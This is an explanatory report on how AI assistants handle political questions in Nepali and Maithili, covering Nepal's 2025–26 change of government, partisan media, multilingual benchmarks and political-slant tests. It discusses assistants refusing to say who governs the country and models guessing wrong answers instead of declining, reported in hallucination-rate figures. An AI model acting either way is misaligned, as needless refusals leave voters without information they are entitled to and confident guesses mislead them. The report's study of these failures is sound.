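# How AI assistants answer political questions in low-resource languages with partisan media

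## Background: how an assistant answers, and why Nepali politics is a hard case

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language, and many can search the web first. People ask them about parties, candidates and voting rules much as they would ask a search engine, but get one finished answer instead of a list of pages to compare. The quality of that answer depends a good deal on what people have written about the subject, and in which language. There is a vast amount of text on American and British politics, including work by full-time fact-checking organisations. Most languages have little of this, and in many countries the outlets that do publish lean towards a party.

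Nepali is a low-resource language, Nepal's media are partisan, and the country's politics changed radically between September 2025 and March 2026. Researchers have published few direct tests of how assistants handle political questions in Nepali, so much of the evidence comes from other languages.

Suppose a voter in Kathmandu asks an assistant in December 2026 who the prime minister is and which party leads the government. The correct answer is Balendra Shah and the Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP, roughly "National Independent Party"). Few political questions are simpler, since the answer is a matter of public record. An assistant can still get it wrong, and the likely error depends on how it produces its answer.

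### Three routes to a reply

An assistant can answer from memory, look the matter up, or decline to answer.

When an assistant answers from memory, it relies on what its language model learned in training. The model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large body of text, while an algorithm adjusts billions of numerical weights to improve the predictions. The resulting weights make some continuations of "the prime minister of Nepal is" more probable than others, but they contain no list of prime ministers. The model generally gives the name that was most often and most consistently associated with those words in the training text. That text stops at the model's cut-off date. Companies usually release a model some months after its cut-off and keep it in service for a good while longer. Events after the cut-off don't change the weights, and an assistant with search switched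 off has only those weights to rely on.

In retrieval, the assistant searches for documents and bases its answer on them. The model first has to classify the question as needing a search. It then writes one or more queries, which need not be in the user's language. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, software extracts passages from a few of them, and the model composes a reply from those passages, usually with links. Any of these steps can go wrong for the voter in Kathmandu. The model may skip the search because the question looks simple. An English query brings up the English-language press, while a Nepali query returns a largely different set of pages. Old articles also stay online. A report from early 2025 that calls K. P. Sharma Oli the prime minister was accurate when it appeared, but its text doesn't show that he has since lost the post. Even when the page is current, the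 model may mix the new passage with what it learned in training and give the right name with the wrong party.

A refusal is a reply that declines to answer, sometimes pointing the user to another source. Companies produce refusals by training the model to turn down certain requests, or by placing a filter in front of the model that recognises a topic and returns a standard text. A refusal cannot name the wrong person. Refusing to say who had won would have been sensible on the night of 5 March 2026, when the votes were still uncounted. Refusing to tell a voter in December who governs her country is a failure, though a milder one than giving her a wrong name. How much it harms her depends on where she looks next, which is usually the same press that a search would have drawn on.

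Users often cannot tell whether a reply came from retrieval or from training data. Links are a sign of retrieval, but a fluent Nepali sentence without links looks the same whether the training text behind it is three months or two years old.

### Two changes of government in seven months

On 4 September 2025 the government of Oli, who leads the Communist Party of Nepal (Unified Marxist-Leninist), or UML, blocked Facebook and 25 other social media platforms that had not registered with the state. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and about the small circle of politicians who took turns in office. They organised protests on Reddit and then Discord, according to *Misinformation During Nepal's 2026 Elections*, a report by Center for Media Research – Nepal. On 8 September security forces fired on the protesters and killed 19. The next day crowds burned state buildings and party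 offices, and Oli resigned. That report puts the final death toll at 75 or more, and State Media Monitor's country profile, *Nepal*, puts it at 76 or more.

Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, then led a caretaker government formed to hold an election, which took place on 5 March 2026. The RSP won 182 of the 275 seats in the House of Representatives, two short of a two-thirds majority. Shah, a rapper and structural engineer who had been mayor of Kathmandu, took the oath on 27 March, and his government had Oli in custody by the next morning (Rana, 2026, *A generational change in Nepali politics*).

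What a model produces from memory should therefore depend on where its training text stops:

| Training text ends in | Prime minister at that point | Party leading the government |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | K. P. Sharma Oli | UML, with the Nepali Congress |
| December 2025 | Sushila Karki | None (caretaker government) |
| April 2026 or later | Balendra Shah | Rastriya Swatantra Party |

Each row was correct when the training text ended, so stale answers are hard to spot. They are specific and consistent with one another, and many genuine documents support them.

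Some of the difficulty remains even with a late cut-off. According to Center for Media Research – Nepal, three forces have dominated the country's politics since the 1990s: the Nepali Congress, the UML, and either the king or the Maoists. Their leaders, including Oli, Sher Bahadur Deuba and Pushpa Kamal Dahal, are linked to the office of prime minister in decades of text, while Shah is linked to it in only a few months of text. The RSP itself was founded only in 2022.

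Party names add to the confusion. The UML and the Maoist Centre merged in 2018 as the Nepal Communist Party, and the Supreme Court revived them as separate parties in March 2021. By the 2026 campaign, a party led by Dahal was using the Nepal Communist Party name again, and the UML was not part of it. A model trained on text from all these periods may well assign Oli to the wrong party.

Retrieval works much better for events of this kind, but recent headlines about the office can be easy to misread. On 22 November 2026 the government put its energy minister, Biraj Bhakta Shrestha, in charge while Shah made a two-day state visit to India (The Kathmandu Post, *Biraj Bhakta Shrestha named acting prime minister as Shah heads to India*, 2026). An assistant that trusted the newest page about the prime minister's post would have named Shrestha, and might have gone on naming him after Shah returned.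 A week earlier, the same newspaper had published an opinion column about Rabi Lamichhane, the former television presenter who founded the RSP, and his claim that he has a right to intervene in the government. *Who is the real prime minister?* (2026) is an argument about power inside the ruling party, but a system that quotes only a sentence or two could easily present it as a dispute over who holds the office.

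### What "low-resource" means for Nepali and for Maithili

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, few datasets and few tools relative to its number of speakers. Nepali is low-resource despite having many speakers. In Nepal's 2021 census, about 13 million people, some 45 per cent of the population, reported Nepali as their mother tongue. Roughly as many speak it as a second language, and India has a few million more speakers. Swedish has fewer speakers but a far larger presence on the web and in the text companies use to train their models.

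The mix of text matters as well as the amount. Nepal has thousands of news sites, but comparatively few reference works, digitised archives and published studies are in Nepali. News therefore probably makes up a large part of the Nepali-language text about the country's politics that a model learns from. If the news is slanted, the slant can enter an answer through both the training text and the pages that a search returns. In English, encyclopedia articles and foreign correspondents' reports would dilute the slant more.

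Nepali still has good digital text and software support compared with the country's other languages, of which the census counted more than 120. Maithili, the second most common language, is the mother tongue of about 3.2 million people in Nepal, or 11 per cent, most of them in the southern plains. Many more speak it across the border in India. It has less digital text than Nepali, and Google Translate added it only in 2022, nine years after Nepali. Both languages now normally use the Devanagari script, as Hindi does, so a system that detects the language of a short question can mistake Maithili for Nepali or Hindi and reply in that language.

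There is also little reporting on some provinces for an assistant to find. *Reading Nepal Through Gadi Wolfsfeld* (Paudel and Khan, 2026), a review of research on Nepali politics and media, describes a national press centred on Kathmandu and its elites. Problems in Madhesh, the province where Maithili is strongest, or in remote Karnali seldom make national headlines unless they involve a disaster, a conflict or an election controversy. A Maithili speaker who asks about a provincial candidate may therefore get a poor answer because there is no reporting to draw on, even if the model handles Maithili well. Researchers should test Maithili separately rather than assume that results for Nepali apply to it.

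### Political parallelism

Political parallelism is the degree to which news outlets and journalists line up with political parties. *Comparing Media Systems* (2004), by Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini, popularised the term in a comparison of 18 countries in Western Europe and North America. When parallelism is high, outlets have visible links to parties or social groups, and journalism tends towards commentary and advocacy. Outlets in low-parallelism systems claim professional independence and look for readers on all sides.

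Hallin and Mancini sorted the countries they studied into three models. In the liberal model of Britain, Ireland and North America, commercial media dominate and the state intervenes little. In the democratic corporatist model of northern continental Europe, the party press has historically been strong, newspapers circulate widely and the law protects journalists. In the polarized pluralist model, found around the Mediterranean, the media are part of party politics, newspapers sell few copies, the state intervenes often and professional norms are weak.

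K.C. argues in *Polarized pluralistic model* (2019) that Nepal fits the last of these, pointing to low circulation, heavy state advertising, past censorship and journalists' party ties. Paudel and Khan accept the comparison but argue that alignment in Nepal is also factional, local and tied to business, and may follow a particular leader, patron or temporary coalition more than a settled programme. A list that labelled Nepali sources as "UML outlets" or "Congress outlets" would therefore go out of date with every split. They add that high parallelism in the system as a whole does not make every journalist a partisan.

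The most visible party links are through the journalists' own associations. *An election of journalists under the shadow of political parties* (Pradhan, 2021) links Nepal Press Union to the Nepali Congress, Press Chautari to the UML, Press Sangathan to the Maoist Centre, and Pragatishil Patrakar Sangh to Rastriya Janamorcha, a small left-wing party. The Federation of Nepali Journalists, an umbrella body, also represents the profession on the Press Council, the state's media regulator, according to Media Landscapes' *Trade unions*. K.C. compared the federation's 13,050 members with more than 24,000 in the associations linked to the Congress and the communists. That comparison is uncertain because officials of the party-linked associations supplied their own totals and had reason to inflate them.

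The federation's 2021 election followed the party alliances of the time. The Congress, the Maoist Centre and a dissident wing of the UML backed one panel of candidates, and Oli's wing of the UML backed the other. The Congress-linked union suspended 11 people for at least six years because they refused to withdraw in favour of its official candidates. Harihar Birahi, a former head of the federation, did not conclude that it had lost its independence. He told Pradhan that leaders who won with a party's help had readily criticised that party once it governed.

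Nirmala Sharma, one of the losing wing's candidates in those returns, had the backing of Oli's faction and trailed in the count. She is now the federation's president, and Peoples' Review's *FNJ launches protest against Press Council ordinance* (2026) reports that she led a sit-in at the RSP's headquarters on 29 November 2026. The federation also scheduled sit-ins at the offices of the Congress, the UML and three other parties to press them for support in parliament, which does not look like a campaign for any one of them, though someone who knows Sharma's history might see the opposition at work. An assistant that found only her history or only the other sit-ins would give a lopsided account of the protest.

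The large daily papers are harder to place than the associations. The best-selling ones sit near the political centre, in K.C.'s judgement, and none of them declares a leaning. An earlier study of his found that 17 per cent of the journalists who covered politics for dailies had a party affiliation. He grants that big houses such as Kantipur, which publishes the country's largest daily, take politically biased positions on certain stories. That does not make them party mouthpieces. Business interests can influence coverage too. When Dabur Nepal's products were alleged to be substandard, outlets that carried its advertising ignored the story, while others covered it extensively.

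Local radio stations and news sites have closer ties to the parties, though the evidence on who owns them is mostly general. K.C. writes that community and cooperative media are not free of partisan interests either. Paudel and Khan treat party-affiliated outlets as a normal part of the system and complain that ownership is opaque. They add that a local authority can exert pressure even without owning a station, because a station that depends on income from government notices may hesitate to investigate the authority that places them. Monitoring of the 2017 elections by the research centre that K.C. chairs found online news highly partisan and mainstream print fairly neutral. K.C. cites that monitoring as unpublished, and it is now nine years old, but it points to a problem for retrieval, because search engines find websites most easily.

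### Five thousand news sites and one state news agency

Nepal's media are less varied than the number of outlets suggests. The Center for Media Research – Nepal lists 5,126 registered online outlets, 4,941 newspapers and magazines, 1,204 radio stations and 249 television stations. Fewer than 1,000 online outlets were registered in 2017, and the number had grown fivefold by 2025. Only about a third of the registered newspapers appear regularly. More than half of all outlets are in the Kathmandu Valley, and many broadcasters fill airtime with music and bought-in programmes because they cannot pay for reporting. These figures exclude unregistered portals, which are especially active in spreading propaganda during campaigns.

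Much of what these outlets publish comes from the national news agency, Rastriya Samachar Samiti, which says it supplies more than 100 newspapers, stations and websites, including private ones. State Media Monitor classifies the agency as captured by the government. A joint secretary of the communications ministry has chaired its board since April 2026, and the same ministry controls appointments at the state broadcaster and at Gorkhapatra Sansthan, the state newspaper company. A search can therefore return the same agency story from a dozen outlets, and an assistant that treats agreement between pages as confirmation would count a single government source many times.

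Money also gives politicians influence over the media. K.C. put the government's share of the advertising market at a quarter. The thesis *Forms and Causes of Media Capture in Nepal* puts it at roughly a third. It argues, from interviews, published testimony and newspaper texts, that politicians in office reward friendly journalists with state funds and jobs, and that the journalists return the favour by reporting selectively or leaving stories out. Omitted stories are harder for an assistant to deal with than selective reporting, because a search cannot retrieve a story that nobody published.

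### What changed after the 2026 election

The new government tried to redirect the advertising money within days. On 31 March it instructed public bodies to advertise only in state-owned media, but the Supreme Court annulled that decision on 14 July. On 2 May, an ordinance (a decree that the president issues on the cabinet's advice) removed 1,594 public appointees, including senior figures at all three state media organisations. The ordinance lapsed because parliament did not endorse it, but State Media Monitor notes that the dismissals remained valid.

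Relations with the private press also deteriorated. In July a journalists' union complained that people had parked vehicles across the entrances of the Kantipur Media Group, the news site Online Khabar and Himalaya Television. Ekantipur (2026) reported the complaint in Nepali, under a title that translates as "Pressure on independent journalism is contrary to democratic principles". Ekantipur and The Kathmandu Post both belong to the Kantipur group. Their reporting on the dispute may be accurate, but they are parties to it, and the media on the other side are under the government's own ministry. A search in Nepali or English for how the government treats journalists will find few Nepali outlets without a stake in the dispute.

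The main dispute at the end of 2026 is over a second ordinance, which would amend the Press Council Act. It would extend the journalists' code of conduct to people who produce journalistic content online, including influencers who call themselves media workers, and it reportedly includes a duty to disclose sources. Repeat offenders could lose state benefits. In *Press Council Ordinance* (2026), Peoples' Review criticizes the measure, concedes that false reports are a real problem, and asks why a government with a near two-thirds majority did not bring a bill to parliament. This cabinet often uses ordinances and had issued 13 in under eight months, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Balendra Shah administration goes fast with ordinances* (2026).

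As of 3 December the amendment was not in force. President Ramchandra Paudel signed a tourism ordinance that day but held back the one on the press because he thought parliament should deal with it, according to The Kathmandu Post's *President clears tourism ordinance, stalls two on press and Gen Z protests* (2026). A voter who asks whether the Press Council can investigate a website without a complaint should hear that the government has proposed this and the president has not agreed. A Nepali-language search may well lead to a different answer. Online Khabar (2026) ran a headline that translates as "Ordinance has increased the Council's jurisdiction, can investigate media content without a complaint". Only the text below it explains that the cabinet had sent a recommendation to the president's office.

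Dates are a more mundane problem. Nepali-language news normally uses the Bikram Sambat calendar, in which 15 July 2026 is 31 Asar 2083. Its year begins in mid-April and so overlaps two Western years, which probably explains why Peoples' Review dates the Press Council Act to 1991 and The Kathmandu Post to 1992. The calendar does not explain other errors. The 29 November report on the journalists' protest said the coming sit-in at the Nepali Congress would be on April 27. Peoples' Review's *FNJ intensifies nationwide protest against interference in press freedom* (2026) shows that it took place on Monday 30 November. An assistant that relied only on the first article would have repeated an impossible date and linked to a genuine news page as its source.

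Accurate figures can mislead too. In the 2026 Reporters Without Borders press freedom index, Nepal rose from 90th to 87th place out of 180, while its score fell from 55.20 to 54.80, its lowest since the index adopted its present method in 2022. A supporter of the government could quote the higher rank and an opponent the lower score. Shah had been in office for only a few weeks when the index came out, so neither number reflects much of his record.

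### Fact-checkers

Independent fact-checks could help an assistant choose between conflicting accounts, but Nepal produces few. South Asia Check, which began in 2015, closed in 2023 for lack of funds. NepalFactCheck has operated since 2020 and NepalCheck since 2022, and TechPana, a technology news outlet, began regular fact-checking in 2024. Center for Media Research – Nepal describes these fact-checkers as short of money and staff, with a limited audience and no adequate tools for local languages. The center's authors work in fact-checking and have an interest in its funding, but the closure of South Asia Check supports their account.

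During the 2026 campaign, fact-checkers had only a few programs for detecting AI-generated material, and none was adequate for edited audio. They could not trace TikTok posts once users had deleted them, and nobody keeps a systematic archive of such content. To check a doctored clip of a politician's speech, a fact-checker has to find the original recording, often years old, and listen to all of it in Nepali. NepalFactCheck and TechPana published 102 checks in the final month before the vote, while monitors around the country logged ten times as many doubtful items. A search for a rumour would therefore often have found the rumour but no correction.

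## Benchmarks: what models know and can write in Nepali

### How much Nepali text there is

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies much of the training text for language models. More than 40 per cent of it is in English, and well under 0.1 per cent is in Nepali. Nepali Wikipedia has roughly 30,000 articles, while English Wikipedia has about seven million.

Researchers have built their own Nepali text collections, but these are small too. *NepaliGPT* (Pudasaini, Shakya and colleagues, 2025) lists three earlier ones, the largest with just over 100 million words, and presents a new one of 383 million tokens. NepBERTa, an earlier Nepali model, was trained on about 800 million words, all from news. Large commercial models are trained on trillions of words, so these collections combined would make up well under a thousandth of the total.

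The way software splits text into tokens, the short strings of characters that a language model works on, adds to the shortage. Most tokenizers, the programs that do the splitting, start from the bytes in which a computer stores text and merge sequences that occur often in a large sample. Common English words end up as one token each, but Nepali is rare in the sample, so its words tend to stay split into several tokens.

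A Nepali sentence can take many more tokens than its English translation, depending on the tokenizer. *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) gives the example नेपालको राजनीति अत्यन्तै निराशाजनक छ। ("Nepali politics is deeply disappointing."). Both versions have five words, but the English takes 40 bytes and the Nepali takes 103, because each Devanagari letter, vowel sign and punctuation mark needs three. A tokenizer with no merges for Devanagari would turn the Nepali sentence into 103 tokens, whereas the English one needs about seven. A tokenizer built for Nepali needs six, one for each word and one for the full stop.

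Commercial tokenizers fall between these extremes and have improved. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published a sample greeting that took 90 tokens in Hindi with the old tokenizer and 31 with the new one, while the English version went from 27 to 24. Hindi uses the same script as Nepali but has much more text online, so Nepali probably still takes somewhat more tokens than Hindi.

Tokenizers can also damage the text. Baral and colleagues found that the default settings of three Nepali models deleted about 45 per cent of the vowel signs and other marks attached to letters. The word for "of Nepal" in the example lost a vowel this way. Restoring the marks raised NepBERTa's score on their test from 0.79 to 0.88 out of 1 but lowered the score of another model that had been trained on text without them.

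### Why thin text leads to wrong answers

A model trained on thousands of wordings of a fact can usually produce it in response to an unfamiliar question. If the fact appeared in only a few news reports, the model may instead give an older answer that was more common in its training data, which is why a model may still name Oli as prime minister instead of Shah.

Names make it harder for a model to use what it learned in one script when working in the other, because it must first connect the different forms of a name or title. The English-language press writes "K. P. Sharma Oli", while a tweet in the *NEPSEE* data calls him Khadga Prasad Oli, in Devanagari, and shortens "prime minister" to two letters. Balendra Shah is widely known as Balen.

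*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) added the English name of the person or thing to questions in other languages, or replaced the local name with it. Models then recalled substantially more facts and answered more consistently across languages, so they must already have stored many of the facts but failed to retrieve them from the local name. *PolyFact* (2026) cites research on another kind of failure, in which a model reached the right concept but did not convert it into the right words in the target language.

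Some knowledge that a model learns in one language is barely available to it in another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) took a model trained on English, continued its training on Persian, and altered the training data to isolate facts that the model could have learned only in English. The study used 500 facts, some about subjects known worldwide and others about subjects rooted in the Persian-speaking world. Only a small fraction of what the model had learned in English was available in Persian. Most of that was general knowledge, and facts related to Persian culture transferred at much lower rates. Like Nepali, Persian uses a different script from English. If knowledge transfers as poorly to Nepali, foreign coverage in English will do less than one might hope to correct a model's Nepali answers about Nepal.

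*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) measures how much the answers of four models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 12B, differ between languages. Researchers asked each model every question 20 times in each language and compared how often each answer came up. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two languages produce the same answers in the same proportions and grows as the answers diverge. The average ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. By subject, the distance was smallest for capital cities, at 0.13, and largest for people's occupations, at 0.41. The published averages do not include Nepali, but questions about a politician's current post seem closer to those about occupations than to those about capital cities.

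### Nepali in the multilingual benchmarks

The most widely used multilingual benchmarks were first written in English. Global-MMLU is a translation of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, into 42 languages including Nepali. A good score shows that a model can understand a Nepali question about physics or American law, but is only weak evidence that it knows about Nepal.

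Companies do not always publish results for Nepali. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives Global-MMLU scores for 14 languages besides English, but not for Nepali. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4 per cent of its English score in Hindi and 98.5 per cent in Yoruba, a Nigerian language with far less text. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures are 96.6 and 87.0 per cent. The best models answer translated questions almost as well as English ones, but someone using a cheaper model in a low-resource language may still notice a difference.

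Locally written questions are a better test of local knowledge. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, up from 44 languages in the first version, *INCLUDE* (2024). Most of the questions come from school, university, professional and licensing exams. They include 1,316 four-option questions from Nepal, written in Nepali. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the top score on these, with 90.5 per cent correct.

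That score is high for a low-resource language and well above the same model's average of 79.7 per cent across all 91. Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing countries' scores, because each country's questions come from different exams of different difficulty. The score therefore does not show that the model knows Nepal better than other countries.

The same warning applies to Maithili, but the results are poor by any standard. The best model, Gemma 3-12B, got 47 per cent right and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 37 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing. The test had only 245 questions, so the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. All the questions came from India, and it is unknown how well any model answers Maithili questions about Nepal.

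Romanou and colleagues also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they require, and political questions fall into several of their categories. The table gives Gemini 3.5 Flash's average for each category across all languages, with political examples added.

| What the answer depends on | Political example | Correct in original language | Correct in English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing local | None (mathematics, physics) | 81.1% | 75.5% |
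| The country's rules | The minimum voting age | 77.7% | 69.7% |
| A well-documented fact about a place | The head of state | 86.4% | 81.7% |
| A fact found mainly in local sources | The career of a minor provincial politician | 75.2% | 63.3% |

The gap between the last two rows matters most for elections. The four leading commercial models in the test scored an average of 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on well-documented facts. A voter who sees an assistant name the prime minister correctly still has little idea how well it will answer questions about her provincial candidates.

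The table also compares scores in English and the original language. On questions about particular places, 18 of the 20 versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored higher in English, by up to 11 points. Surprisingly, all four commercial models scored higher in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. The commercial models have probably processed enough local text to learn local facts directly, which would fit the Persian finding that such facts transfer poorly. Bad translation could explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English and people did not check every translation.

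Individual answers still vary with the language, even in strong models. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 9 per cent of the local questions it answered correctly in English wrong in the original language, and 21 per cent of those it answered correctly in the original language wrong in English. For the small open model Llama 3.1-8B, 58 per cent of the correct English answers became wrong in the original language. Most of that loss seems to reflect general difficulty with the language, because the loss was nearly as large on questions with no local content. Romanou and colleagues do not report these comparisons separately for Nepali.

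### No score for Nepali politics

*INCLUDE-2.0* has 7,547 political science questions across all languages, but no published breakdown shows how many are in Nepali or how models scored on those. Exam questions also tend to cover settled matters such as the structure of parliament, so a model could do well on them and still fail questions about the March 2026 election. No published benchmark appears to score factual answers about Nepal's parties, candidates or voting rules.

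Baral and colleagues come closest to testing models on political language. They collected tweets by nine Nepali politicians and two journalists, and two readers labelled the tone of each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. On the sentences where the readers agreed, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.90 out of 1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.89, without special training. Models built for Nepali and trained on the task did about as well. Sarcasm caused some of the worst mistakes. For example, NepBERTa classified a tweet as positive when it blamed Oli for the deaths of girls who had not received justice and then offered him Children's Day greetings.

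Leading models can usually distinguish praise from attacks in statements by Nepali politicians. This is useful for summarising a speech, but it doesn't show whether the models can identify the speaker's party.

The closest work on voting rules is *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026), which describes a system that retrieves passages of Nepali law and must either answer in their exact words or state that they contain no basis for an answer. Its developers evaluated whether answers were true and whether the retrieved text supported them. The second check alone would not be enough for election law, because an answer quoted from a repealed section would pass it.

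Other Nepali tests are less relevant to political questions. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026) uses Nepal's school textbooks, but only for science and mathematics. *Consolidating and Developing Benchmarking Datasets for the Nepali Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2024) includes a test of positive and negative sentiment, built partly by translating English examples.

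Nepal lacks a benchmark like India's *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), which contains questions on Indian government, law and the constitution, drawn from school textbooks and books for civil service exams. Each question has a single correct answer of one to five words. The same approach would work in Nepal for questions about rules, because the country has a written constitution and published election laws, but it would not work for contested claims about parties.

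### LEAF: 14,000 questions from Nepali users

Exam questions are neatly written and come with four possible answers, unlike the questions Nepalis actually type to an assistant. The best evidence on how assistants handle those comes from health. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,035 people in 45 municipalities across all seven provinces. Most were ordinary community members, and about a fifth were volunteer health workers. Between October 2023 and February 2024, the participants put questions to a chatbot, mostly on their phones, during workshops organised by the researchers' field staff.

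The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. One version relied only on the model's training, while the other could also retrieve passages from 22 booklets, leaflets and training manuals, most of them from a government health centre. After discarding greetings, empty conversations and other unusable material, the researchers had 14,132 questions. Four specialists graded the replies.

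Under the LLM Evaluation Framework (LEAF), a reply was "proper" only if it was accurate, relevant, adequate, up to date, not too long, in the language of the question, and free of safety, offensiveness and confidentiality problems. Only 35.1 per cent of replies passed. While 62.1 per cent were accurate, 43.8 per cent of the accurate replies had some other fault. Another 13.8 per cent were inaccurate.

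The most common fault by far was leaving out something important, which probably made up 74 per cent of the recorded faults. Sharma and colleagues write that 74 per cent of all responses were inadequate, but 35 per cent were proper, and a proper answer has to be adequate, so at most 65 per cent could have been inadequate. Their percentages for the five usability faults also add up to exactly 100, which suggests they are shares of faults. Some figures in the discussion section differ from those in the results, including 58.8 per cent for accuracy, but the results section's figures for proper and accurate replies are consistent with each other.

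The researchers caused part of the problem by capping the length of replies in tokens, and 65 per cent of replies stopped in mid-sentence. GPT-3.5 used OpenAI's old tokenizer, which needed 90 tokens for a Hindi greeting and 27 for the same greeting in English. A cap that left room for a complete English answer could therefore have cut off a Nepali one after about a third. It is impossible to say how many replies would have been proper without the cap.

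About 84 per cent of the questions were in Nepali, but only 73.5 per cent of the chatbot's replies were, so at least one reply in ten switched to English. Another 7.5 per cent mixed languages, sometimes including Hindi. Most users typed Nepali in the Latin alphabet, as many people do on a phone, while the chatbot mostly replied in Devanagari.

Sharma and colleagues later put 100 of the questions to GPT-4. Accurate answers rose from 26 with GPT-3.5 to 50, and proper ones from 1 to 12. GPT-4 gave 21 inaccurate answers, 17 of them when it replied in Latin letters to a question in Latin letters. It did better when it answered such questions in Devanagari. GPT-3.5 had been accurate on 62 per cent of the full set, so these 100 questions must have been unusually hard. The results therefore show that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, but they don't give a reliable accuracy rate.

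The 35.1 per cent figure should not be applied to political questions in 2026, because the model is three years old, the length cap distorted the result, and facts about contraception, unlike political facts, are much the same in every country. Voters will probably type in Latin letters too, and Anthropic still advises customers to submit text in its native script for the best results. *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (2026) tests three small open models on Nepali in Latin letters, but none of the large assistants.

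Incomplete answers could also matter in an election. Nepali voters receive two ballots for the House of Representatives, one for a candidate in their constituency and one for a party list. A reply that explained only the candidate ballot might be accurate and still lead someone to waste their party vote. Outdated information made up less than half a per cent of the faults recorded in the health study, but it would surely make up more in answers about the politics of a country that changed governments twice in seven months.

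### Models built for Nepali

NepaliGPT is an attempt to build a Nepali model from scratch. Pudasaini and colleagues collected text from five news sites, including Ekantipur and Online Khabar, and added existing collections and English data translated with Google Translate. They trained a model with the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on a single graphics processor for a little over three days. They then trained it further on 4,296 questions and answers, most of them also translated from English.

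Their tests measured fluency. The model reached a perplexity of 26, meaning that at each step it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens. Three people judged whether its text made sense, and the researchers reported a coherence score of 81 per cent. In one test, the model was given the start of a news sentence about a National Assembly meeting and correctly added that the meeting had been postponed. This shows that it had learned how such reports usually end, but not that it had information about that meeting. *Towards Nepali-language LLMs* (2025) also relies mainly on perplexity to evaluate another GPT-2-style model. Neither perplexity nor coherence ratings would detect a fluent sentence that names the wrong prime minister, or political slant learned from the news sites.

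Even a test with right and wrong answers can mislead when the model is small. *Arkios* (2026), an English and Nepali model, took a reading test in which it had to reply with the letter A, B, C or D. It scored 24 per cent in Nepali, no better than chance, but it also scored only 23.6 per cent in English, so the letter format was the problem. Scoring the text of the answers instead raised the Nepali result to 30.6 per cent, which is still low.

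### How often models guess

An assistant that doesn't know a fact can admit it or make something up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do each with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model must answer from memory. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm's "hallucination rate" is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate varies widely among leading models. According to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 and Gemini 4 Argon at 4.

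A model that guesses at the same rate in two languages gives more wrong answers in the one where it can answer fewer questions. Suppose it guesses on 59 per cent of the questions it cannot answer. Out of 100 questions, it would give about 12 wrong answers if it could answer 80, and about 30 if it could answer only 50. The guessing rate might also be higher or lower in another language.

Developers have to balance these errors against unhelpful refusals to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than its predecessor, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The training data runs to June 2026, late enough to include Shah's election, but the card also notes that output quality varies by language.

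AA-Omniscience uses English questions. Researchers have counted declined answers in a few other large languages, for example in *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), but comparable figures for Nepali do not seem to exist. The Nepali data described above can't supply them because *INCLUDE-2.0* requires an answer letter for every question, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge, and LEAF has no label for "I don't know" responses.

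## Experiments on political slant: how the language of the question changes the answer

Political slant is a systematic tendency to favour one side. An assistant can be slanted even if it gets every fact right, for example if it regularly sets out one party's case in detail and gives its opponents a single sentence. Slant is harder to measure than accuracy because people disagree about what a neutral answer would look like.

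Researchers use two main methods. They ask the model to rate a fixed list of political statements, or they have it write freely about a topic and measure which side the text is closer to. With both methods, answers can shift when the same request is made in another language. The findings conflict on how large the shift is, and few of the experiments deal with political parties.

### The Political Compass Test

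The most widely used list of statements is the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire from a public website. Its 62 statements include "The rich are too highly taxed" and "All authority should be questioned". For each statement, the respondent picks one of four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. The answers produce an economic score from −10 (left-wing) to 10 (right-wing) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

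Models often reply with a paragraph instead of picking an answer. Researchers then run a stance detector, a second program that classifies the paragraph as agreement or disagreement. A mistake in translating the statements or classifying the replies can look like slant in the model.

The test has many critics. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that the test's makers have published little about how they wrote or tested the statements. One statement is about astrology, and others are loaded. The scoring also relies on Western assumptions about which opinions go together, which is a problem in countries where people combine them differently.

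Another objection is that voters rarely ask an assistant to rate a statement. Faulborn and colleagues tested 11 models using both ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 and freely worded replies. In eight of them, the slant measured from the ratings differed greatly from the average for the free replies. Small changes in wording also affected the results. One version of Llama 2 that had not yet been trained as a chatbot scored far to the right when the request began "Please respond" and moderately to the left when it began "Give your opinion". Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, cite research in which reversing the phrase "agree or disagree" could change a model's answer.

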